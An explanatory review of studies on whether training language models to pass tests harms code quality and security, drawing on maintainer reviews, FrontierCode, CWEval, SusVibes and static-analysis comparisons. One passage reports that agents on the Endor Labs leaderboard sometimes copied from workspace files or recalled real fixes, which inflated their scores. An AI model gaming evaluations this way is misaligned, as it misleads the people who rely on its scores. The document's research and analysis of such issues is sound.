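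Even if maintainers' acceptance rate really is rising more slowly than test scores, that would not show that the code is getting worse. Test scores rose by roughly 29 points a year. If maintainers always considered 57% of passing patches good enough to merge, the acceptance rate would rise by only about 16 points a year, which is 12 or 13 points slower, with no change in the quality of passing patches. The measured difference is slightly smaller than that. So the trend fits training that neglects what the tests don't check at least as well as training that makes it worse.

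### Why the maintainers asked for changes

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which could be that the patch failed to fix the issue properly, broke other code, or was poor in quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model.

Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without correctly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more issues than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. They rejected most of the extra passing patches for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only a few more issues than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

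METR also estimated each model's time horizon on these issues, once from the test results and once from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests (95 issues) | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
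| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The differences between neighbouring values in the last column mean little. SWE-bench Verified gives only rough ranges for how long an issue takes, and few of its issues are very short or very long, so the estimates extrapolate beyond most of the data. But for every model, the horizon based on maintainers' judgments is shorter than the one based on tests, and for Sonnet 4.5 it is about a sixth as long.

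The sequence of Claude models could reflect a closing capability gap, with models learning first to pass the tests, then to fix the issue properly, and finally to write code that a maintainer likes. Training on tests could also produce much the same order, because it rewards working code directly and good style only by accident. The improvement in Sonnet 4.5 shows that patches need not get worse as more of them pass. That improvement could come from greater ability or from a reward for code quality that Anthropic has not disclosed.

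A difference in capability alone explains GPT-5's results less well. GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many issues as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, so it seems to have been about as good at getting code to work, yet the maintainers liked its code much less. It also over-edited far more than Claude Sonnet 4 in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with single functions. Some difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models probably explains this, but it could just as well be the pretraining data or the preferences of the people who rated answers as the reward for passing tests. The agent software, which came from the research organization Epoch AI and was the same for all five models, may also have suited some models better than others.

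Five models are too few to separate these explanations. Four come from one company, each differs from the next in many ways, and none has a version from before its test-based training. With only about 60 passing patches per model, two models' acceptance rates could also differ by 15 points by chance.

#### One round of review

The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers, whereas people usually revise a patch after review. A maintainer who requests changes may well accept the next version, so the technology news site The Decoder went further than the evidence when it reported that about half of the passing solutions would never get merged. METR does not claim that the models cannot satisfy maintainers, and thinks that better prompts and agent software could fix many of the quality problems.

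The study covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The normalized gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the larger gap reflects higher standards across the project or just that maintainer's.

METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It had maintainers review 31 patches that failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Those patches were not a random sample, but correcting for errors at that rate hardly changed the results.

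### A smaller comparison in 2025

The maintainer study followed a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* (2025), which used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. METR was trying to explain why experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI in an earlier experiment, even though models scored well on benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests used to score its code. The code passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

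METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches in full and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had typically needed for the whole task.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
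| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

In one of the four, the task was to cut a piece out of a text without splitting emoji made of several characters. The model's function worked, but it was longer than the human one, counted characters with new code instead of the project's existing function, and added redundant input type checks. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation.

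The 2025 study was much stricter than the 2026 maintainer study. It counted missing tests and documentation as failures, and the human solutions to its tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study. These differences may explain why none of its patches were ready to merge, while many in the maintainer study were. Its reviewers were also not maintainers of the projects, and they knew that a model had written the patches.

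Apart from problems with the main function, the problems in the table are about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. If that were also true across many attempts at the same task, a reward for passing tests should lead to neglect rather than degradation. Four passing patches on different tasks are very weak evidence that it is.

METR suggested at the time that training with automatically checked rewards might make models better at work that a program can check than at other work. It added that this gap would be less likely to last if language models could judge that other work well enough to provide a reward for it.

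### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses language models as judges in this way, but to measure models instead of training them. Its 150 tasks come from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, sells a coding agent called Devin.

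Maintainers set out in advance what they would require of a patch, and tests, scripts and a language model then apply those criteria, so maintainers do not look at each patch. For example, the agent has to write its own tests, and these must fail on the original code, because a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. Another check penalizes over-editing by limiting which files a patch may change and by how many lines. Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the share of all criteria that it meets, with each criterion weighted.

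In one task, the agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for all the warnings a program prints. The hard part is handling warnings that run over several lines. Of the two simplified versions below, the first is what the maintainer requires and the second is what Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote.

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";

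LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both print the same text to the same place, so a test of the output cannot distinguish them. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will send half of the message to the file and half to the screen. This flaw is real, but it only matters when the program changes. It also shows how strict the benchmark is, because this criterion is a blocker even though the task description does not mention multi-line warnings.

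When Lu and colleagues introduced the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply about 87% on the easiest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50, so an Anthropic model again outscored one from OpenAI. The scores do not show whether GPT-5.5 failed more often on quality or on correctness.

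Cognition claims in the announcement that the grading is far more accurate than that of other benchmarks, but describes the 81% reduction inconsistently. In one place it is a reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and in another it is a reduction in all grading errors compared with several leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, which also makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

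#### Whether the gap has narrowed

Scores have risen since June. According to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, the best score on the hardest 100 tasks was 54.6% in early October, by Claude Opus 5.5. That is 20 points above Opus 4.8's score in June, but it comes from a revised version of the benchmark. The lowest of the 18 scores on the site is 31.8%, nearly as high as the best score in June, so the revision may have made high scores easier to get, unless the site lists only strong models. However, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version also gives a zero to runs flagged for looking up solutions online, which lowers scores. Cognition has since moved its own leaderboard to version 2.0.

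A higher score means that more patches meet the maintainers' criteria. We can't tell from it whether the gap between passing tests and being mergeable has narrowed, because the published scores combine correctness and quality. A model could raise its score just by solving more tasks, even if the same share of its working patches still failed on quality. To measure the gap, Cognition would have to publish how many patches pass the functional tests and how many of those fail another blocker.

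Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 5 cleared all the blockers in 57.6% of its attempts at the 150 tasks and had an average score of 53.8%. Attempts that fail a blocker score zero, so those that cleared them all scored about 93% on average (53.8/57.6). The model's acceptable patches therefore apparently meet most of the maintainers' lesser requirements too. However, the 93% probably includes credit for the blockers themselves, and we can't tell from these figures how many of the other attempts worked but failed on quality.

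If the gap has narrowed, greater model ability is only one possible reason. Developers could also use checks on patch size, style and the agent's own tests to score quality during training. Lu and colleagues have offered to evaluate any developer's models on their benchmark.

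## Security flaws across three generations of models

The natural baseline is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), an early study of GitHub Copilot. It gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs to complete, each written so that a careless completion could contain a serious weakness. About 40% of the programs Copilot produced were vulnerable. The model behind Copilot was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on code from GitHub, so it tended to continue a program the way people would have, whether or not that was safe.

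Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which it is easy to write insecure code, so the 40% rate does not apply to everyday programming. They also did not check whether the programs worked. Training on passed tests came later and may have made insecure code more or less common.

### Measuring function and security together

Santos de Moura and colleagues used the benchmark CWEval to test code from 32 models for both function and security. The models span three generations in each of seven families and were released between February 2024 and August 2026. Five of the families have public weights (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax) and two have private weights (Google and OpenAI). Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800. The task descriptions do not mention security.

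The study reports two measures. The functionality-security gap is the share of all programs that work minus the share that work and are secure. The insecure share of working programs is that gap divided by the share of all programs that work. The two measures can move differently, as in this made-up example.

| | Work | Work and are secure | Gap | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
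| Older model | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30 points | 50% |
| Newer model | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 30 points | 33% |

The newer model writes twice as many secure programs as the older one, and a smaller share of its working programs are insecure. But for both models, 3 in 10 of all programs pass their tests and have a vulnerability. That figure matters more to somebody who accepts every program that passes its tests. The share of working programs that are insecure is the better guide to whether training has changed how a model writes working code.

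### What changed in seven families

The table shows how many percentage points the gap for each family's main model has changed since the first generation. A negative number means the gap narrowed. For fifty attempts, a task counts as solved if at least one program works, and as solved securely if at least one both works and is secure. Changes in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Family | Second generation, one attempt | Third generation, one attempt | Second generation, fifty attempts | Third generation, fifty attempts |
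|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | (−1.1) | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| Google | −6.5 | (−2.7) | −11.4 | −10.7 |
| MiniMax | (+1.0) | −5.6 | (−0.2) | −8.5 |
| Qwen | (+0.5) | −5.0 | +7.4 | (−3.3) |
| Z.ai | (−1.4) | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | (+0.5) | −3.7 | +3.6 | (no clear change) |

Every model family narrowed its gap by the third generation on at least one of the two measures, but none closed it. In the newest main models, the single-attempt gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

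The results for Google's models were much like the made-up example. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The gap between the two went from about 31 points to 28, and the insecure share of working programs fell from about 45% to 30%.

The gap for OpenAI's models fell from 30 points with GPT-4o to about 10 with GPT-5, but was 13 points eleven months later with GPT-5.6 Sol.

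In all seven families, the third generation wrote more programs that were both working and secure than the first, and its single-attempt gap was no wider. The insecure share of working programs therefore fell in every family, although Google's and Moonshot's gaps narrowed only slightly. If training on tests generally made code less secure, one would expect that share to have risen, because this kind of training became a large stage of model development during 2025, between the first and last models of most families.

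However, the trend does not show that greater ability made the code safer. Any of these developers may have rewarded secure code without saying so. Peng and colleagues published CWEval in January 2025, so newer models may also have trained on its tasks and secure solutions.

Reasoning could explain some of the improvement, because the first OpenAI and Google models did not reason before answering and the later ones did. It can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's models narrowed the gap by 9.4 points though none of them reasoned.

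Comparisons between large and small models of the same generation give some support to the capability gap. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 such comparisons, counting results for one attempt and for fifty attempts separately. The difference was significant in nine, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of those. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose single-attempt gap was 4.8 points narrower than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Google released Flash six months after Pro, so newer training may have made up for its smaller size.

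### "Smarter, but not safer"

An earlier study on the same benchmark, *Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, 2026), was more pessimistic. It tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten attempts per task, and concluded that security had improved only marginally in the GPT and Claude models and had stagnated in Llama, the only family with public weights.

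The gap narrowed more in the paper's results than "marginally" suggests. The summary cites a narrowing of about 5 points, which is roughly the change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o alone. The gap had narrowed by 21.6 points by GPT-5.2 and by 12.9 points by Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ten attempts, the remaining gap was 10 points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout.

The two studies agree closely on OpenAI's models. Cannavale and colleagues found that the single-attempt gap fell from 36.0 to 14.4 points, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found that it fell from 30 to 13. The gap fell in the earlier study even though GPT-5.2's reasoning was switched off, which is further evidence that reasoning was not the main cause of the fall.

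The two studies disagree mostly about models with public weights. Llama, the only such family in the earlier study, did not improve significantly, but all five such families in the later study did. Google's newest main model, whose weights are private, has a gap of 28 points, close to Llama 4 Scout's 29.6. Whether the weights are public therefore predicts little, and "not safer" describes Llama better than it describes models in general.

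### One attempt against fifty

Santos de Moura and colleagues did not ask the models for secure code, so their study can't show directly whether the models would have written it on request. The results for fifty attempts are a rough substitute. If a model occasionally writes a secure program for a task, it is able to, and its insecure programs are more likely to reflect a tendency than a lack of ability.

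A model can score high on this measure even if very few of its programs are secure. If one of its 100 programs for a task is secure, a random sample of 50 includes it half the time. If five are secure, the sample includes at least one of them about 97% of the time.

In every family, the gap was smaller with fifty attempts than with one, so some of the insecure code comes from models that can do better. For example, DeepSeek's second-generation model, V3.2, is the same size as V3, but its gap was 11.4 points smaller with fifty attempts and almost the same with one. V3.2 seems able to write secure code for more of the tasks, but its usual answers did not improve to match.

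But most of the gap remains even with extra attempts. In the study by Cannavale and colleagues, going from one attempt to ten reduced the gap from 14.4 to 10 points for GPT-5.2 and from 29.6 to 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout. On many tasks, then, the models repeatedly wrote working programs but never a secure one.

That could be a lack of ability or a very strong habit, and more attempts with the same prompt cannot show which. A rare secure program doesn't prove that the model understood the danger either, since it may have used the safer of two library functions by luck.

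Differences between programming languages are more informative. A program that accepts signed tokens should specify which signing method it allows. In Go, 73% of working programs failed to do this, compared with 4% in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name a method. In another task, the Python prompt imports an unsafe loader for data files, and about four in five working programs used it. The JavaScript loader is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs were insecure.

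Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always cleaned a user's input before putting it in a web page in Go and Python, where that takes a single call. It never did so in C, where it would have had to write the cleaning function itself. The model could evidently recognize the danger, but it used the shortest solution that worked. Rewarding models for passing tests would not discourage this, but they could also have learned it from people, who do the same.

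### Line breaks in logs and headers

Two flaws hardly improved in any family. *Log injection* is the easier one to see, as in this simplified function.

```python
def log_message(log, time, message):
    log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {message}\n")
```

If an attacker sends a message that contains a line break followed by `[12:05] Received: payment approved`, the log shows a second entry that looks genuine. Removing line breaks from the message prevents this. The other flaw, *HTTP response splitting*, comes from leaving line breaks in the headers that a web server sends with a page. It can give an attacker control over the page.

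In every language, nearly all working programs had these flaws. In the header tasks, the code checked the type of the value but then used it without removing its line breaks, which the models are surely able to do. A habit of adding checks therefore does not necessarily make code secure.

Training on tests did not introduce either flaw. According to Cannavale and colleagues, every working program by GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, both from April 2024, already had them. People often write log messages this way too, and ordinary tests rarely include a message with a line break. This is consistent with models learning the habit from human code and later training not correcting it.

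GPT-5 was the only main model to make real progress, with more than half of its working header programs secure. GPT-5.6 Sol lost some of that gain. When GPT-5.2 was tested without reasoning, 98% of its working header programs were insecure. GPT-5 may therefore have needed reasoning to avoid the flaw, although the models differ in other ways.

Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that developers add both flaws to their training data for secure coding, citing a fine-tuning method called SafeCoder. This method may make models worse at writing code that is both working and secure. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a model fine-tuned with it wrote much less such code than the original model did.

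### Flaws that came back

Some newer models make mistakes that their predecessors avoided, which is harder to explain by a lack of ability. In one task, a function searches a text for something the caller supplies. Earlier models wrote code that searched for the exact characters, but code from the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treats the caller's input as a *regular expression*, which describes a pattern of characters. That makes the function more flexible, but if an attacker supplies a pattern such as `(a+)+$` and a text with a long run of a's followed by a b, the search may run for hours.

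Out-of-bounds reads, in which a C program reads memory past the end of its data, show an even sharper reversal. Both studies found this flaw in OpenAI's newer models but not in its older ones. These are the rates that Cannavale and colleagues report among working programs:

| GPT model | Insecure | Claude model | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% |
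| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% |

The paper attributes the flaw to more ambitious code. The older models wrote simple, cautious programs, while the newer ones tried low-level optimizations and handled memory incorrectly. If this is right, the older models avoided the flaw but were not necessarily better at handling memory.

Both jumps happened in spring 2025, when test-based training was becoming a large part of model development, so they may be side effects of it. A reward for passing tests might favour flexible code if such code passes more often, and a reward for speed might favour low-level tricks. Neither study compares the pass rates of the two kinds of program, and the models changed in many other ways that spring. Santos de Moura and colleagues also warn that the results for several types of flaw are based on only one or two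 tasks, so a jump from 0% to 100% may reflect a single program that the newer models write differently.

### Qwen 3 Coder

Qwen 3 Coder, the second generation of its family, specializes in code. Among the 16 types of flaw with the highest rates, it was clearly the least secure of the three main Qwen models on six, and Qwen 3.5 was more secure again on all six. On its own, this seems to fit the idea that test-based training makes code less secure, since the effect might be largest in a model that specializes in code.

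Qwen used reinforcement learning heavily to train Qwen 3 Coder. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Qwen's announcement that it trained the model to "solve real-world tasks through multi-turn interactions using tools", with 20,000 environments running in parallel. The quoted passage doesn't specify the reward, but tests probably supplied much of it, because Qwen (2026) describes training a later model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on verifiable coding tasks with feedback from running the code.

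Several other things could have made the model less secure. Its pretraining data was 70% code, according to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, so it may have learned more of people's bad coding habits. It does not reason before answering, while the Qwen models before and after it do. Qwen also used reinforcement learning on its general models.

With one attempt, Qwen 3 Coder's gap was about the same as its predecessor's, but with fifty it was 7.4 points wider. This can happen when a model's answers become more uniform. Suppose the older model writes secure code 10% of the time on one task and 60% on another, while the newer model's rates are 0% and 70%. Both average 35%, but with fifty attempts the older model nearly always finds a secure solution to both tasks, and the newer one only to the second. Reinforcement learning could have this effect because it repeatedly favours the same successful answers.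 Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples could too.

The gap with fifty attempts also widened for the second-generation models from Z.ai and Moonshot, which are general models. Moonshot's third-generation model, Kimi K2.7 Code, specializes in code, but its single-attempt gap was 3.7 points narrower than that of Moonshot's first-generation model. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), a security vendor's report, found that code-specialized models wrote secure code 51% of the time and general models 52%. These results make Qwen 3 Coder weak evidence that training on tests causes insecure code.

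### Agents in real projects

Each CWEval task requires one short function. SusVibes, the benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, has 186 tasks in which an agent adds a feature to a real project, such as the password check with the timing leak. The reference solutions average 175 lines, and the projects average more than 200,000. The projects' developers had once written each feature insecurely and later fixed it, so the benchmark has both ordinary tests and security tests.

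This selection makes the benchmark hard by design, because the developers' own first attempts would all have failed the security tests. A low score therefore does not mean that an agent is worse than a person. The selection also means that the insecure versions were in public code, where models could learn from them.

With SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a working feature for 57.0% of the tasks and one that was also secure for 11.8%, so about four in five of its working features were insecure. The comparison between two generations of Gemini is more relevant to training.

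| Agent software | Gemini 2.5 Pro: works | Works and is secure | Gemini 3 Pro: works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.3% | 6.5% | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| OpenHands | 19.9% | 8.1% | 50.5% | 10.8% |
| Claude Code | 12.9% | 3.8% | 34.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a larger number of secure features than Gemini 2.5 Pro with all three programs. The insecure share was about 65% for both models with SWE-agent, but it rose from 59% to 79% with OpenHands and from 71% to 81% with Claude Code. Some of that rise could come from harder tasks, so the paper also compares the models on tasks that all four tested models had solved. On those tasks, an average of 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

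The evidence for this apparent degradation comes from few tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 tasks with each program, and the other models had not solved all of those. With SWE-agent, the newer model was the more secure of the two. The results are good evidence that Gemini's security did not improve as much as its ability to write working features, but only weak evidence that its security got worse.

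#### Telling the agent what to avoid

The ordinary prompt already included a general reminder about security. In a further experiment with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent either chose the relevant types of weakness from a list of 79 before starting, or was told the exact type the task was designed to test.

| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working features |
|---|---|---|---|
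| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Exact type of weakness given | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Even giving the agent the exact type of security flaw helped with only about six more tasks out of 186, a gain of 3.3 points. That is barely distinguishable from chance, since Endor Labs, a security company that runs its own version of the benchmark, puts the uncertainty of a single run at 2 to 3 points. When the agent chose the types itself, it picked about seven per task and still often missed the right one.

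Asking for smaller edits worked in every setting that Zhu and colleagues tried, which suggests that the large edits were a habit. Here the agent usually failed even though it knew what to avoid, so the problem seems to be a lack of ability, at least for a model from May 2025 working in a large project. The agent has to understand the surrounding code as well as the type of weakness, as with the timing leak.

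#### Newer agents

Newer agents write more working features, but most of those are still insecure. On the 200-task Endor Labs leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working features for 55.3% of tasks and features that were also secure for 7.8%. The software company Hyrax (2026) reports that the best entry in June 2026, GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor, reached 84.9% and 24.0%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 48 points to 61, while the insecure share of working features fell from 86% to 72%. The two entries used different agent software, which may account for part of both changes.

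Some scores on this leaderboard have been too high. Compagna (2026), writing for Endor Labs, found that agents had sometimes copied from files left in the workspace or recalled the project's real fix from training. After he corrected for this, security scores were still far lower than functionality scores.

Kadam, who included SusVibes in his October 2026 tests, reports that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. He tested 13 current models on several benchmarks, and the more capable ones generally wrote more secure code. This again fits the capability gap better than a general decline caused by training on tests.

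## Static analysis of code from weaker and stronger models

In Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models, the models that solved the most problems also wrote the cleanest code, in both maintainability and security. This is the best evidence for the capability gap, the explanation that models write flawed code because they cannot yet do better.

He measured ability by the share of 155 programming-contest problems that a model solved in one attempt. The contests took place after 1 July 2026, so the models are unlikely to have seen the problems in training. The analyzer SonarQube then counted maintainability issues in the models' answers to two sets of quality-related tasks, and security issues in their answers to 470 prompts based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The speed score, on which higher is better, compares how many processor instructions a program needs with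 how many other solutions need. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Contest problems solved | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Security issues per 1,000 lines | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 21.4 | 3.40 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 21.1 | 3.39 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.8% | 22.6 | 3.59 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 61.7% | 24.1 | 3.84 | 78.6 |
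| Kimi K3 | 55.3% | 24.3 | 3.80 | 78.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.1% | 26.1 | 4.41 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 26.5 | 4.53 | 78.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 29.2 | 5.14 | 79.4 |

Across all thirteen models, the correlation between problems solved and issues found is −0.96 for maintainability and −0.97 for security, where −1 would put every model exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. The maintainability correlation is still −0.93 without the three weakest models, so they do not create the pattern by themselves.

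A correlation close to −1 means that the points fall near a straight line, but the effect can still be small. Opus 5.5 solved more than three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b, but it had only 27% fewer maintainability issues and 34% fewer security issues per line. If the straight line continued, a model that solved every contest problem would still have about 17 maintainability issues per thousand lines. However, counting per line understates the difference between Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, because gpt-oss-120b also wrote longer programs. It averaged 1.31 maintainability issues per program, while Opus 5.5 averaged 0.67.

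Kadam also reports a correlation of 0.95 between problems solved and the share of CWEval programs that both work and are secure. That figure is less informative because the share rises when more programs work, even if the code is no more secure.

### Speed as the exception

Stronger models did not write faster code. The correlation between problems solved and the speed score is only 0.22, and gpt-oss-120b, which solved the fewest problems, scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5. Short functions may leave little room to improve speed.

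The result is different when speed is the task. On GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks in which an agent has to make an existing project run faster, models' scores correlated strongly with their ability to solve ordinary repository tasks (0.95 and 0.98). Some correlation is expected, because a model has to understand a project to speed it up without breaking it. But the result also suggests that stronger models are better at writing fast code but don't do so unless asked, as one would expect if training had neglected speed.

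### What the comparison says about training

The most capable models have probably had the most training to pass tests. If that training generally made code harder to maintain or less secure, something else must have more than offset the damage. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a general decline in code quality. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the improvement, because the thirteen models come from many developers, and the stronger ones may also have had better training data or a reward that included an undisclosed term for code quality.

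Kadam's conclusion that stronger models write cleaner and safer code "by default" goes too far for maintainability. The prompts in both sets of maintainability tasks stated a requirement, such as a naming style or a length limit, so the stronger models may have done better partly because they follow instructions better. Kadam himself makes this criticism of the two benchmarks. His conclusion is sounder for security, because those prompts did not ask for secure code.

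He analysed repository tasks separately, and there too the more capable models had less structural erosion (correlation −0.97). This pattern is much more regular than the ups and downs between successive Claude and GPT models in *SlopCodeBench*. Quality can rise across the whole market even if it falls from one release to the next.

The work is a single-author preprint. Kadam discloses that language models screened the studies for his review, extracted the data and helped draft the text. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the screening, scored the programs for readability, and was one of the models he compared. To check for bias, he had GPT-6.1 Sol score the programs too, and its ranking of the thirteen models was similar but not identical. He and a colleague also rated several hundred programs by hand without knowing which model had written them. His ratings agreed closely with the analyzer's counts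 (a correlation of −0.81), but outside raters would have been a stronger check.

### Asking for quality and choosing among answers

When Kadam added an instruction to write good code, the four models he studied in depth produced 4 to 7 more maintainability issues per thousand lines, and their programs became 9% to 14% longer. Measures from outside the analyzer hardly changed, so the instruction seems to have made the code longer without making it much better or worse.

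The extra instruction may have failed because it mostly repeated, in general terms, a quality requirement that the ordinary prompts already named. This is a simpler explanation than that the models do not know how to write cleaner code. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible, a much more specific request, reduced over-editing in every setting that Zhu and colleagues tried. General requests can also work. In a study cited in Kadam's review, telling the model to act as a developer who follows best practices for maintainability reduced the warnings, though it also slightly reduced correctness.

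It worked better to sample several answers, keep the programs that passed the example tests in the prompt, and prefer those with the fewest analyzer warnings.

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines, one answer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 12.8 |

The cleanest of four answers from gpt-oss-120b had 21.8 issues per thousand lines, almost the same as a single answer from Opus 5.5. By this measure, the weakest of the thirteen models can write code about as clean as the strongest usually writes. Nobody changed the models or told them what the analyzer looks for, so the cleaner programs were already among their ordinary answers.

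Some of the drop is an artifact of the method, because SonarQube's counts include reports from the tools used to select the answers. But Opus 5.5's readability scores, which were not used in the selection, also rose for all four models, by 0.3 to 0.7 on a five-point scale. So the improvement is at least partly real, and lack of ability cannot explain all of the difference between a model's usual answer and its best one.

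A reward for passing tests doesn't measure this difference, so training could plausibly leave it uncorrected. But the result doesn't show that training on tests made the typical answer worse, because nobody measured how the same models' answers varied before that training.

Choosing by warnings can also reduce correctness. As the number of answers grew from 1 to 16, the share of HumanEval+ tasks that Gemma 4 31B solved fell from 96.1% to 90.9%. Kadam suspects that the selection increasingly favoured minimal programs that passed the few example tests but not the hidden ones.

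### What analyzers miss and miscount

Different analyzers can give very different results on the same code. In one study that Kadam cites, Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of a set of generated programs, depending on the model, while CodeQL flagged between 9% and 17%. A clean report also doesn't guarantee good code. In another study, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand, and in a third, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks.

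One trivial habit can also dominate a count of findings. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench problems. On hard problems, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averaged 62 Pylint findings per program and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14, although their programs were about equally long. Nearly all of the difference came from one category, in which Nemotron had almost one warning per line, probably because it used a style of indentation that Pylint flags. An automatic formatter could fix the indentation in a second, but in a raw count these warnings outnumber the serious flaws in the program.

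Length is a more general problem. Longer programs give an analyzer more to flag, so Huang and colleagues also calculate

density = total findings / total lines of code × 100,

leaving out blank lines and comments. Their figures for OpenAI's o3 show how much the choice matters.

| o3 at high effort | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per program | 12.3 | 36.6 |
| Pylint findings per program | 6.4 | 9.6 |
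| Pylint findings per 100 lines | 52 | 26 |
| SonarQube maintainability issues per program | 0.69 | 2.18 |
| SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 lines | 5.6 | 6.0 |

Pylint finds more issues in o3's code on hard problems, but their density, the number per line of code, halves. SonarQube's density hardly changes. Pylint's density falls partly because some of its findings, such as a missing description at the top of the file, can occur only once per program, so a longer program spreads them over more lines. Neither the count nor the density is the true measure of quality, so reporting only one can mislead.

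Unfinished programs also distort the results. A program that leaves out half of the required logic is short and simple, so an analyzer finds few issues in it. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyse correct programs separately. Kadam counted issues in all programs, whether or not they worked. More of the weaker models' programs fail, so counting them all probably made these models look better than they are. It is therefore unlikely to have created the link between ability and quality.

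### Sonar's conflicting results

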